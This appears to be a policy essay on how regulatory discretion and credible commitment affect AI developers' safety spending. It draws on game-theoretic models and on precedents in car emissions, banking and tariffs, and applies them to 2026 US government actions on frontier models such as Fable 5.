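A regulator that will judge many models has a reason to be strict with this one. Suppose that developers watch what it does. If it ever lets a careless model through, they skip safeguards from then on, but if it blocks the model, they take the threat seriously. Blocking costs society 50 now and gains it 10 in each later round, the difference between 60 and 50. If the regulator gives each round a weight of δ relative to the one before, the later gains are worth 10δ/(1 − δ). Blocking pays when

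10δ/(1 − δ) > 50, which means δ > 5/6, or about 0.83.

The weight δ depends on the official's patience and chance of still holding the job. An official who cares as much about next year as about today, but ignores whatever happens under a successor, needs to expect more than five later rounds in office before a block is worthwhile. Five rounds take a year and a quarter if a comparable case comes up every three months. If one comes up each year, they take five years, which is longer than many political appointees last. Officials with short tenures therefore find it hardest to enforce the standard, which is one reason governments hand such decisions to independent bodies.

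Enforcement is even less credible when everyone knows which round will be an official's last. In that round the official has no reputation left to protect and will approve a carelessly developed model. Developers know this and will skip safeguards in that round whatever happened before, so the official gains nothing by being strict in the round before it either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Barro and Gordon note that trust of the kind in their model cannot be rational if everyone knows when the game will end. Officials rarely know in advance which case will be their last, though a president in a final term comes close.

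Reputation also depends on how long developers remember a broken promise. If they forgave the regulator after one round, as people do in Barro and Gordon's main case, the regulator would lose 50 by blocking and gain at most 10, so blocking would never be worthwhile. Barro and Gordon could not satisfactorily explain how long people hold a broken promise against a government, so they acknowledged that their theory allows many outcomes.

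Emergencies make it harder for a regulator to enforce its standard. If a foreign rival's launch made immediate release worth 150 to society instead of 100 in one round, blocking the release would mean a loss of 100, and the regulator would enforce the standard only if δ exceeded 0.91. Barro and Gordon found that a government under pressure, in wartime for example, is more tempted to break its word and gives the future less weight. The best rule it can keep in their model therefore allows some extra inflation in bad times, in exchange for being stricter than the government would like in quiet ones.

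In these calculations, the regulator had a reputation for blocking careless models and passing careful ones. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 created a different reputation. Other developers could learn from it that the government was willing to stop a model, but not what would have kept the model on the market. Barro and Gordon describe a milder case, in which people cannot fully tell whether the government or bad luck caused high inflation, so governments sometimes lose a good reputation undeservedly.

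Developers may still invest when they doubt the threat, as long as they do not dismiss it entirely. In the invented example, safeguards are worthwhile once the developer thinks a block is more likely than not. *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) develops this argument more fully for car standards. In its model, an agency always wants to enforce, while a president would sometimes prefer to grant relief but may be too weak or too busy to overrule the agency. Companies do not know whether the president is able to do so. Granting relief shows them that the president can, and they then no longer invest ahead of time, so even a president able to overrule the agency may let a costly standard stand.

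In the last round of Kleit's model, companies make this fraction of the ideal early investment:

(1 − p)(a + b) / (a + b(1 − p)),

where p is the chance that the president can step in, a sets the cost of early improvements and b the cost of late ones. If b is twice a, an even chance of relief still leaves companies making 75% of the ideal investment. Kleit adds that a president facing an election soon may give the future less weight, which makes relief more attractive. All of this concerns doubt about enforcement, and doubt about what the standard itself requires has effects of its own.

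### Hold-up and the ratchet effect

A regulator can also discourage safety investment by demanding too much after the developer has invested, which economists call hold-up. Suppose the regulator in the invented example really would block a careless model, so the developer must spend 30 on safeguards to earn anything. Once that money is spent, release is still worth 60, so the developer would rather accept further demands costing almost 60 than abandon the model. If it expects those demands to cost more than 30, it would lose money overall, so it does not build the model and society gets nothing instead of 60.

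A regulator that counted the developer's costs in full would not ask for that much, because extra safeguards could remove at most 10 of expected harm. Hold-up on this scale requires officials who give little weight to a company's costs or who want something other than safety, such as free services or cooperation in an unrelated dispute. The government's bargaining position towards Anthropic at the end of June 2026 was similar. The company had already paid for its safeguards and was losing sales every day when it made its commitments to the Commerce Department. Nothing public shows that the commitments were expensive or that Anthropic objected to them.

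Firms can also deliberately avoid an irreversible investment so that the regulator has to drop its rule. Gersbach and Glazer (1998) find in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* that an emissions tax may not solve this problem but that tradeable pollution permits can, even if no firm trades them. One explanation is that a firm that has cut its pollution can sell its spare permits to one that has not, so a holdout ends up paying its rivals and cannot easily bring down the standard for everyone. Such permits suit pollution because emissions from different factories add up. Making one AI model safer does not cancel out the danger of another, so this remedy has no obvious equivalent in frontier AI.

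Under the ratchet effect, good performance leads to stricter requirements. Suppose the developer finds a way to reach the same low level of harm at a cost of 20 instead of 30. If officials find out, they may conclude that it can afford another 10 of safeguards and require them on the next model. By keeping quiet, the developer saves 10 in every later round. It also has reason not to exceed the current standard, because that would reveal what it can manage. When OpenAI published how much compute its monitoring uses in August, it also showed any future regulator what a large developer can bear.

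Publishing a standard and promising not to raise it for some years would reduce both problems. It would also commit the regulator to any mistakes in the standard, which matters more when the technology changes every few months than when it changes over decades.

### US car emissions after 1970

Congress came close to testing these ideas on the American car industry. It had good reason to distrust voluntary progress, because in 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. On the last day of 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require cuts of at least 90% in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. Carmakers did not yet have the technology, and Congress meant to force them to develop it.

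Congress also included what the courts came to call a safety valve. The head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the standards for one year if a company had tried in good faith and the technology was still not available. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, a history of catalytic converters written for the US transport department, and Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, record what became of the deadlines:

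| When | Who acted | What happened to the standards, in grams per mile |
|---|---|---|
| December 1970 | Congress | 0.41 for hydrocarbons and 3.4 for carbon monoxide from 1975; 0.4 for nitrogen oxides from 1976 |
| April and July 1973 | EPA | One-year delays, with interim limits of 1.5 for hydrocarbons and 15 for carbon monoxide in 1975 |
| 1974 | Congress | Hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits put back to 1977, nitrogen oxides to 1978 |
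| Early 1975 | EPA | Hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits put back another year |
| 1977 | Congress | Hydrocarbons put back to 1980 and carbon monoxide to 1981; nitrogen oxides loosened to 1.0 from 1981 |

Dexter dates the final carbon monoxide limit to 1982, a year later than Lee and colleagues do. Depending on the date, it took effect six or seven years late. The hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late, and the final nitrogen oxide limit was two and a half times the one Congress had first required. In June 1975, President Ford asked Congress to freeze the existing standards until 1981, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975).

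The first of these delays followed a court ruling that describes the time inconsistency problem almost exactly. In the spring of 1972, Volvo, Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and International Harvester asked for the one-year suspension, and the EPA refused. The four American companies challenged the refusal in court. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the decision back to the agency. Only one of the 500 vehicles that carmakers and suppliers had tested met the limits, and no car had been driven the 50,000 miles over which the limits applied. The EPA had adjusted this data to predict that the companies could comply, using assumptions that the judges found doubtful.

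The judges also looked at what the EPA could do if its prediction proved wrong. In theory it could shut down the industry in 1974 for missing the standard, but the court took into account that the agency "would undoubtedly never" use this power, since about one American job in seven depended on making cars. The bill's main sponsor, Senator Muskie, had said during the debate that he expected Congress to step in if a shutdown seemed imminent.

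George Allen, an EPA enforcement official, saw an advantage in refusing the delay because the agency could relax the standard later if nobody could meet it, but probably could not take back a delay that the industry turned out not to need. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that relaxing the standard late would hurt whichever company had prepared to meet it. Ford appeared to lead General Motors in emission control, and the available controls made cars accelerate worse and use more fuel. If the agency relaxed the standard after Ford had retooled its factories, Ford would be selling worse cars than the competitor that had done less. The court weighed these harms against the small extra pollution from a one-year delay and concluded that wrongly refusing the delay was the greater risk.

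EPA administrator William Ruckelshaus granted the carmakers their delay on April 11, 1973, after more than two weeks of new public hearings. The U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reprints his decision and the reasons for it. He feared that fitting catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gas chemically, to every new car at once would cause shortages and defects severe enough to disrupt the economy. Instead, he set limits strict enough to require converters on all passenger cars shipped to California, about a tenth of national sales, and looser limits elsewhere.

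Ruckelshaus's decision may also show the ratchet effect, in which a company that names a figure it can reach gives the regulator a starting point for asking for more. Ford had proposed a carbon monoxide limit of 17 grams per mile for California, and Ruckelshaus set 9. He wrote that he was holding Ford and General Motors to their commitments to gain experience with converters there. The evidence is at most suggestive, because General Motors had offered a figure even lower than 9, though only in return for easier testing.

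Carmakers lobbied and the retreats came, but General Motors still put converters on every 1975 car, Chrysler on 75% of its cars and Ford on 70%. New cars that year had to meet a hydrocarbon limit of 1.5 grams per mile, about 83% below the 8.7 grams for cars without any controls. In the strictest version of the theory, a finite game, carmakers would have done nothing and waited for the retreat. Kleit built his model of uncertain enforcement partly to explain why they installed the devices at all. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) also analysed the episode as a strategic game.

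When Ford and Chrysler asked Congress in 1973 to freeze emissions standards, General Motors testified that catalytic converters were ready. Its motives were partly commercial. It had spent $215 million developing converters, by one estimate. It also had the worst fuel economy of any American manufacturer in 1974, and it told Congress that converters would save drivers enough fuel to cover their price of about $150. A rule that lasts long enough for one company to invest in complying can gain a defender inside the industry, because the company wants to recover its costs and does not want rivals to escape them. Anthropic's support in 2026 for one set of legal requirements covering every frontier developer fits that pattern, though the company would also have other reasons for it.

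Outside suppliers and rival carmakers made the standards harder to dismiss. In March 1964 carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of them from independent firms, and by August the carmakers had found that they could fit controls for the 1966 model year. In the 1970s the chemical company Engelhard publicly contradicted its customers about what converters could do. Engelhard later said that Chrysler had dropped it as a supplier in retaliation, which Chrysler denied. By the end of 1972 Honda had an engine that met the original 1975 standards without a converter, and in 1976 a Volvo with a new type of converter met even the original nitrogen oxide limit in Californian tests. These results made it hard for Ford and Chrysler to maintain that the standards were impossible, though critics noted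 that the Californian tests were easier than the EPA's and that the Volvo system had been shown only on a four-cylinder engine.

Who could grant delays may also have mattered. In a paper that Lee and colleagues summarise, David Gerard and Lester Lave argued that the EPA was a more credible regulator than the car safety agency because postponing the EPA's targets took an act of Congress. The safety agency could postpone its own targets, including its requirement for automatic crash protection such as airbags, and that programme stopped and started. In later papers, including *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005) and *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007), Gerard and Lave compared emission rules with car safety rules and argued that the way officials carry out such policies has a marked effect on innovation.

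The EPA's authority to grant one-year delays on its own complicates this argument, because the agency used it. Longer delays required a public vote in Congress, which is a higher barrier, but Congress approved them twice. Lee and colleagues also think the comparison gives too little weight to the technology, because converters and airbags needed different kinds of collaboration between carmakers and suppliers.

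Despite these disagreements, it is clear that companies correctly expected the government not to close them down, and that the threat still influenced them because they could not be sure how much relief they would get or when. Something similar happened with fuel economy. Congress set standards in 1975, carmakers petitioned for relief in 1984 and 1985, and the government granted it only after the model years in question had begun, according to Kleit. By then companies had no time to redesign their cars, and a company refused relief could have complied only by selling fewer large ones.

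Frontier AI resembles the car industry in some respects. A few companies dominate it, they hold most of the evidence about what is feasible, and safeguards can make the product worse to use, as Anthropic found when its filters blocked harmless requests. But blocking one model is much less damaging politically than closing a car factory, because the developer can keep selling its older models. The threat of a block is therefore easier to believe, and the shutdown of Fable 5 supports this.

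Foreign competition strengthened the EPA's position in the 1970s, when Honda and Volvo showed that carmakers could meet its emissions rules, but in 2026 opponents of strict AI oversight cited Chinese models as a reason to hurry releases. The National Academy of Sciences told the EPA that delaying its standard by a year would add little pollution, because 1974 cars already had to be much cleaner than older ones. But a dangerous AI model might do most of its damage within weeks of release, so officials cannot treat a late correction as nearly harmless. The most important difference is that the EPA could measure emissions in grams per mile, and carmakers could run the same test years beforehand.

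### Banks that stay open too long

Bank supervisors face the same temptation, with a clearer political motive. A bank with too little capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, is likely to lose more if it stays open. Closing it brings immediate headlines, lost jobs and angry depositors, while the losses from waiting come later, possibly in someone else's term of office. Choosing not to enforce the capital standard is called forbearance, and a bank that expects it has less reason to hold capital.

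*The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005) examines whether elections affect when governments intervene in failing banks. It follows large private banks in 21 emerging economies during the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one. The difference remained after Brown and Dinç controlled for the state of the economy, each bank's condition and loans from the International Monetary Fund. This is what one would expect if officials give the future less weight near an election. It is harder to explain as a technical judgement about individual banks, since their finances do not follow the electoral calendar.

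In the 1980s, US supervisors let many insolvent savings institutions keep operating, and the eventual bill for taxpayers grew. Congress responded with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991. The act sorts banks into five categories by capital and requires supervisors to impose stricter measures as a bank falls from one category to the next, starting with a plan to restore its capital and limits on its growth. Once a bank's tangible equity, a narrow measure of capital, drops to 2% of assets or less, supervisors must normally put it into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days.

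The act deals with time inconsistency by requiring officials to justify inaction and by starting with small penalties that do little harm to society, so a bank can believe officials will impose them. Supervisors can still make some exceptions. The main weakness is that the trigger depends on reported capital, and a bank that is slow to admit its bad loans can report healthy capital until shortly before it collapses.

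Banks resemble frontier AI developers more than carmakers do in one respect, because the danger is often invisible from outside and supervisors have to rely on the institution's own records to assess it. But a bank is usually already failing when supervisors hesitate, and its owners gain by gambling with its remaining assets, while the developer of an unsafe model may be highly profitable. A public insurance fund pays for many bank failures, which gives the government a direct financial interest in acting early, whereas nobody keeps a comparable account of the harm an AI model might do.

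Under a rule modeled on the 1991 act, a model that scored above one level on a measure of danger would need extra testing, and a higher score would lead to limits on release. The US government's classified hacking test is such a measure, but when a model crosses its threshold, the government only invites the developer to share the model voluntarily. Developers also cannot see the threshold when they decide how much to spend.

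## How unpredictable or personal decisions change what a firm spends on safety

A developer that doesn't know what standard its model must meet has to guess, which can lead it to spend either more or less on safety. It may know that officials will judge the model's safety but not how much safety they will require. Or it may suspect that they will decide partly on other grounds, such as which company is asking or whether its chief executive has offended someone. People complain about both situations as "discretion", but safety counts for less only in the second.

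### When a developer doesn't know where the standard lies

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that vague standards, such as a duty of reasonable care, can make firms either less careful or more careful. A careless firm has some chance of escaping liability, which weakens its incentive to take care. But each extra bit of care also makes a court less likely to find against the firm, so a firm that is unsure what the standard requires has a reason to leave a wide margin.

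Let x be the risk that a firm imposes on others, L(x) the expected harm, and F(x) the chance that the court sets the limit below x, in which case the firm pays for all the harm. At x*, the level of risk that is best for society, what the firm gains from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*).

A firm takes too much risk when the part of the added harm it expects not to pay for is larger than the increase in its chance of having to pay for everything. It takes too little when the increase is larger.

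An example with invented numbers shows how this might work for a frontier model. Approval is worth 100 to the developer, and each unit of safety costs it 1. Officials require 50 units on average, but the actual requirement varies around 50 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of S. The developer learns the requirement only after it has spent the money, so it chooses its spending x to maximize

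100 × (chance that the requirement is below x) − x.

As long as the developer spends anything, its best choice is about 50 + S × √(2 ln(39.9/S)).

| Spread S | Safety spending | Chance of approval | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 95% | 28.6 |
| 20 | 73.5 | 88% | 14.5 |
| 30 | 72.7 | 77% | 4.8 |
| 40 | 0 | 11% | 10.6 |

Spending peaks at about 74 when S is 24, then drops to zero once S passes about 30. At S = 31, a careful developer would spend 72 for a 76% chance of approval, leaving an expected profit of about 4. A developer that spent nothing would still have a 5% chance of meeting an unusually lenient requirement, for an expected profit of 5. Moderate uncertainty therefore raises safety spending by nearly half and large uncertainty eliminates it, even though the average requirement stays at 50. Calfee and Craswell make the same point in response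 to earlier writers, who had assumed that errors in both directions cancel out.

If 50 was the right amount to spend on safety, the developer at S = 20 wastes 23.5, but if officials set the standard too low for the danger, the extra spending is useful.

As uncertainty about a rule grows, a firm's profit falls much more steeply than its spending changes. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, use this to explain why large companies lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will even accept less favourable rules if they are clear. The developer in the example would rather face a fixed requirement of 70, which leaves it a profit of 30, than an uncertain one that averages 50 with S = 10. So AI companies that ask for clear rules may be right that uncertainty hurts their profits, even if it has not reduced their safety spending at all.

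The value of S at which safety spending collapses depends on how much approval is worth to the developer. If approval is worth 200, the developer keeps spending until S passes about 75, but if it is worth 80, the developer stops at about 17. The large companies that have read the unpublished federal framework can estimate the requirement better than a small lab that has never seen it. Keeping the framework unpublished could therefore make the largest developers somewhat more careful while making safety spending pointless for a small lab.

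The effect of uncertainty also depends on the penalty for falling short. In the example, a developer that falls short loses everything, and fear of that loss leads it to keep a safety margin. Calfee and Craswell also considered a milder penalty, under which a firm pays only for the harm beyond what the law allowed. A firm that narrowly misses the standard then pays almost nothing, and uncertainty can only reduce its care.

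A regulator that tells developers to fix the shortfall and come back is using something close to the milder penalty. Suppose late safeguards cost 50% more than early ones. One more unit now costs 1 and saves 1.5 if officials require it, so the developer buys it only if it thinks that is at least two-thirds likely. With S = 20, the developer stops at about 41 instead of 73.5. It makes up any shortfall later, which is harmless if officials check before release and dangerous if they check afterwards.

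A regulator that knows how uncertain developers are can correct for it. Calfee and Craswell suggest changing the penalty or moving the announced standard. In the example with S = 20, officials who want 50 units could aim for 26.5, and the developer would reach 50 out of caution. But few officials could estimate S well enough to do this, and publishing the standard would be easier.

*Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), the version of the model that later writers usually cite, assumes that a court is trying to measure care, even if its decisions are unpredictable. That assumption fails when officials decide on personal grounds.

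### When approval depends partly on favour

Now suppose that officials give some weight to safety and some to whether they like the company. In a second invented example,

chance of approval = (1 − w) × s + w × f,

where s is the model's safety and f the company's favour with officials, both between 0 and 1, and w is the weight on favour. Approval is worth 100 and safety costs 60 × s². The developer does best by choosing

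s = (1 − w)/1.2.

If officials look only at safety, the developer chooses a safety level of 0.83 and spends 41.7. If favour counts for half of the decision, it chooses 0.42 and spends 10.4. Safety falls by about half but spending falls by three quarters, because the last improvements in safety are the most expensive and the developer gives those up first.

Only part of the missing money goes to lobbying. If favour costs as much to win as safety, the developer spends 10.4 on each and keeps the rest. If favour is half as expensive, it spends 20.8 on lobbying, twice as much as on safety.

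The level of favour f does not appear in the formula for s, so a company that officials like and one that they detest cut safety equally. Favouritism leads officials to give less weight to safety for both companies, which weakens their incentives.

That last result depends on adding the two parts together. Officials might instead hold companies they dislike to a higher standard. If they demanded 60 units of safety from a disliked company and 40 from a favourite, and both companies knew it, the disliked one would spend more on safety than under an even-handed standard of 50. Hostility can thus raise safety spending, provided the company can still win approval by being safe enough. A company that expects a refusal whatever it does has no reason to spend anything on safety.

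### Bank supervisors who apply the same rules differently

Even officials who are trying to apply the same rule may reach different answers. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) measured this difference in American banking using a 1994 law that had state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both score the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on the same published scale, which covers capital, loan quality, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. Because the turns follow a set schedule, banks cannot choose the milder supervisor, and supervisors cannot time their exams to when a bank is in trouble.

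Agarwal and colleagues compared the scores that federal and state supervisors gave the same banks in examinations from 1996 to 2010. Federal supervisors made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of the serious ones, to a score of 3 or worse. State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in scores for management quality, which depend most on the examiner's judgement.

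Agarwal and colleagues found that under federal supervisors, banks held more capital, admitted to more bad loans and reported lower profits, while their lending grew no more slowly. Capital is a fair counterpart to safety investment because it absorbs losses. The response was small, 3% to 5% of a bank's usual variation for each extra quarter under federal supervision, though banks had little time to adjust before the supervisor changed again. There were also signs that banks cleaned up their accounts before federal examinations.

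State bank supervisors were most lenient where local unemployment was high, and agencies short of money and trained staff were also lenient. The data did not support explanations based on corruption, including the hope of a later job in the industry. States with a wider gap between state and federal supervisors' ratings had more bank failures. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that leniency lets banks put off fixing their problems.

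This is useful evidence for frontier AI that safety spending can depend on who enforces a rule as well as on what the rule says. But banks knew the rating scale and roughly when the stricter examiner would come, so they faced much less uncertainty than a developer in June 2026, which could not have known which office would judge its model.

### Tariff exemptions and political donations

From July 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative, which reports to the president, imposed tariffs on Chinese goods and let importers apply for exemptions for individual products. Its published criteria included whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests and whether the product was available outside China. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024) matched 7,015 decisions to each company's political donations and lobbying in the 2016 election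 cycle.

Officials approved 1,022 applications, or 14.6%. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's donations to Republicans, whose president was in office, raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points, and the same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points. Lobbying added 2.15 points. Applications that met the published criteria were also more likely to be approved, so the merit of the case, the counterpart of safety here, still counted. In the terms of the invented example, w was above zero and well below one.

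Fotak and colleagues think the penalty for Democratic donations is the most revealing result. A company that lobbies may just be giving officials useful information, but that cannot explain why donating to the other party would hurt its application.

They then ran the same analysis on exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs of the same year. The Commerce Department posted those applications publicly and invited objections, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Across 14,671 requests, donations and lobbying had no relation to the outcome. The same administration ran both exemption processes, and Commerce also shut down Fable 5 by private letter in 2026, so the procedure may matter more than the agency. The comparison is not a clean test of oversight, though, because Commerce approved about 89% of the requests, and favour matters less to an applicant who will probably succeed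 anyway.

Politics influenced the China exemptions even though the criteria were published, and investors could see this. A company's shares rose on news of an approval, adding about $51 million to the median company's market value, but they rose less when its political connections had made approval likely.

The study covers one administration, as Fotak and colleagues acknowledge. The companies also made their donations about two years before the tariffs, so the results show that favour benefited them but not that any of them cut useful investment to gain it, which is the step that matters most for safety spending.

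### Kings, lenders and the limits of the English example

North and Weingast made the general case for credible commitment by studying seventeenth-century England, where investors feared a ruler's discretion. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and monitored the Crown's spending, and kings found it harder to dismiss judges. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. They concluded that people lent more because the Crown could no longer easily refuse to repay.

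Their critics accept that debt grew but dispute the cause or how far the effect spread. England was at war with France for most of those years, so the government needed far more money. The economic historian Gregory Clark found no break around 1688 in returns on land and other private assets, which suggests that ordinary investors had not feared the Crown. Stasavage's finding that credibility depended on partisan interests in Parliament also supports the critics, since lenders had to consider who held the majority as well as what the constitution said.

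Even if North and Weingast are right that limits on a ruler's power encourage lending, a lender's problem is simpler than a developer's. A lender wants its money back, so any binding limit on the ruler helps. A developer that no longer fears arbitrary shutdowns may invest more in everything, including more powerful models. Its safety spending rises only if officials still treat safe models better than unsafe ones.

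### China's technology crackdown

More recently, Chinese officials moved suddenly against technology companies. In November 2020 they stopped the financial company Ant from selling its shares to the public. The next summer they opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company DiDi, whose app disappeared from Chinese app stores, and made private tutoring companies become non-profits.

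Rong, Sokol and colleagues, in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, studied one part of the campaign, the competition guidelines for online platforms that took effect in February 2021. They compared 41 industries where the big platforms had been active with 127 where they had not, from 2020 to 2022. After the guidelines, the exposed industries had 22.66% fewer investments a month than expected from the comparison with the other industries, and 17.37% fewer new firms. Early-stage funding fell most. Rong and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about which business models regulators would tolerate. They also found that new firms in the exposed industries became less like the big platforms.

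Yet venture capital investment in China reached a record $130.6 billion in 2021, 50% more than in 2020, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese tech VC funding reaches record $131bn*. Caixin's *China Venture Funding Hits Record $131 Billion Despite Crackdown* (2022) reported that investors stopped funding companies for a few weeks in the summer, then invested elsewhere. Both findings can be true. If investors moved money from online shopping to robotics, Rong and colleagues' method would count the same money twice, as a loss to the exposed industries and as a gain to the comparison group. The 22.66% is therefore a poor measure of how much investment China lost, although it is a good measure of how far the two groups diverged.

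Specialists disagree about how unpredictable China's regulatory campaign against technology companies was. DigiChina (2023), a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, asked a group of them to look back on it. A lecturer at Leiden University argued that policy papers had signalled much of it since 2018. An analyst at the consultancy Trivium China said the new rules for financial technology were strict and clear, but the internet regulator fined DiDi more than $1 billion without fully explaining why, citing national security. A contributor from the Rhodium Group reported that growth in hiring at the top platform companies was down 50% in December 2021 from a year earlier, during a worldwide boom in technology hiring.

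None of this evidence separates the effect of discretion from the effect of regulation itself. The guidelines were published rules, officials enforced them strictly, and investors may have disliked the strictness more than the vagueness. Starting a company also has little to do with making a product safe. The best evidence here is that founders and investors moved away from whatever officials were likely to examine.

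Frontier developers could also avoid review by publishing a model's weights, since the US framework reportedly exempts open models. Once published, the weights could never be taken back. There is no sign that any developer has done this for that reason, and giving away a model is an expensive way to prevent a delay of a few weeks.

### What AI companies have done since June 2026

No published figure shows how the government's decisions changed safety spending at any AI company. Measuring the effect would require several years of data on each developer's safety budget or staffing, and a way to separate the government's influence from that of new dangers and faster rivals. Companies do not publish this data, though they have disclosed some of their fears and a few of their actions.

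Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26. It told investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The filing also lists the company's dispute with the Pentagon as a risk, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Weeks earlier, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) described similar warnings about the government's actions and attitudes.

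Taken literally, Anthropic's warning is that a strong position on safety could lose it favour, which is worse than favouritism that ignores safety. In the favour example, if each unit of safety also reduced the developer's favour by half a unit, its safety at w = 0.5 would fall from 0.42 to 0.21. But companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, and according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), such warnings about policy are routine. Anthropic's public arguments and its limits on military use are also distinct from its technical safeguards. Officials shut down Fable 5 after hearing that a safeguard was too weak, and nobody has accused them of punishing a developer for a strong safeguard.

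In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry, concluded that the company had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, it may have been thinking of future shareholders rather than the government.

There is better evidence that companies became cautious about what they said. Industry representatives told Politico in late June that they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). A policy adviser who works with the big labs described them as "walking on eggshells". Companies behave this way when they think the White House's favour matters, but keeping quiet costs little and need not reduce their safety spending.

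Releases slowed only briefly. Fortune suggested on June 16 that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model, and ten days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its short list of partners. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had brought about "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". Both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were generally available within two weeks of the Politico article.

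OpenAI then spent more on safety, at least for a time. It paused training in August and expanded its monitoring while the government's criteria were secret and its power over releases was at its widest. The first invented example predicts such an increase under moderate uncertainty. But the security concerns OpenAI cited would have led to the same spending, so the episode cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

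The suspension of Fable 5 is the best counter-example to the claim that unpredictable discretion weakens safety. According to Semafor, Anthropic had dismissed the White House's concerns about the model's safeguards. After the shutdown, with a public share offering approaching and a main product off the market, its staff hurried to Washington. Within weeks Anthropic had trained and deployed a stronger filter. A published rule would probably not have produced that filter so quickly, because a rule written before anyone knew of the technique the filter targets could hardly have mentioned it.

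It is less clear how much safer the model became, because Anthropic says government testers thought highly of the old safeguards too. Money spent under this kind of pressure goes to whatever alarmed the officials, which may not be the largest danger. Some of what Fable 5's return required, such as staff and computing power for government tests, could improve both safety and goodwill, and an outsider cannot tell how much of each the government wanted.

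Other developers saw that a reported weakness can cost a company 18 days of sales, which gives them a reason to look harder for weaknesses before launch. But they could not tell whether the repair or the promises had ended the shutdown. They have a reason to build a better filter if they concluded that officials wanted one, but if they concluded that officials wanted cooperation from a company that had been quarrelling with them, it is cheaper to avoid such quarrels.

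## How an independent regulator is meant to make promises credible, and what undoes it

When officials will be tempted to break a promise or to favour one company over another, the usual remedy is for politicians to give the decision to an agency that does not share the temptation, with a law that stops ministers from overruling it. Economists developed this theory for central banks first and later applied it to regulators.

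### A regulator stricter than the public

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In Barro and Gordon's model, a government that sets inflation itself ends up with a rate of b/a, where a measures how much it dislikes inflation and b how much it values the gains from surprise inflation. If it appoints a banker whose a is twice as large, people expect half as much inflation and the banker delivers it. Unemployment is no higher than before, because people had expected the higher inflation and so it had not reduced unemployment.

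Rogoff did not recommend the strictest banker available. When the price of oil jumps, the public wants the central bank to tolerate some inflation to protect jobs, and a very strict banker will refuse. A simple version of the trade-off gives the public a loss in each period of

π² + λ(y − k)²,

where π is inflation, y is output compared with its normal level, k is how far above normal the public would like output to be, and λ is the weight the public puts on output. Surprise inflation raises output one for one, and random shocks of typical size σ push it up or down. A banker who puts a weight of β on output produces average inflation of βk and cushions a share β/(1 + β) of each shock. The public does best with the β that solves

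βk²(1 + β)³ = σ²(λ − β),

which lies between 0 and λ. If λ is 1 and both k and σ are 5%, a government acting for itself produces 5% inflation on average and cushions half of every shock. The best banker has a β of about 0.31, which brings inflation down to 1.5% but cushions only 24% of a shock.

The same idea works for a threat to block an unsafe AI model. In the invented example used earlier, a model without safeguards was worth 100 to society and did expected harm of 50, so a regulator with society's own preferences released it. A regulator that counts every unit of harm three times would compare 100 with 150 and block the model. Developers know this, so they pay 30 for safeguards that cut the harm to 10, and the regulator approves. Society gets 60 instead of 50. But this regulator also blocks a model worth 100 that does harm of 40 which no safeguard can reduce, and society loses the 60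 it would have gained.

Strictness also makes hold-up worse. Once the developer has paid for its safeguards, this regulator counts the remaining harm of 10 as 30, so it will demand further safeguards costing up to 30. The developer still has 60 at stake, so it agrees and loses its whole profit. A strict regulator's threat to block careless models is more believable, but its promise to let careful ones through is less believable unless something limits the regulator too.

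### Limits that the regulator cannot change

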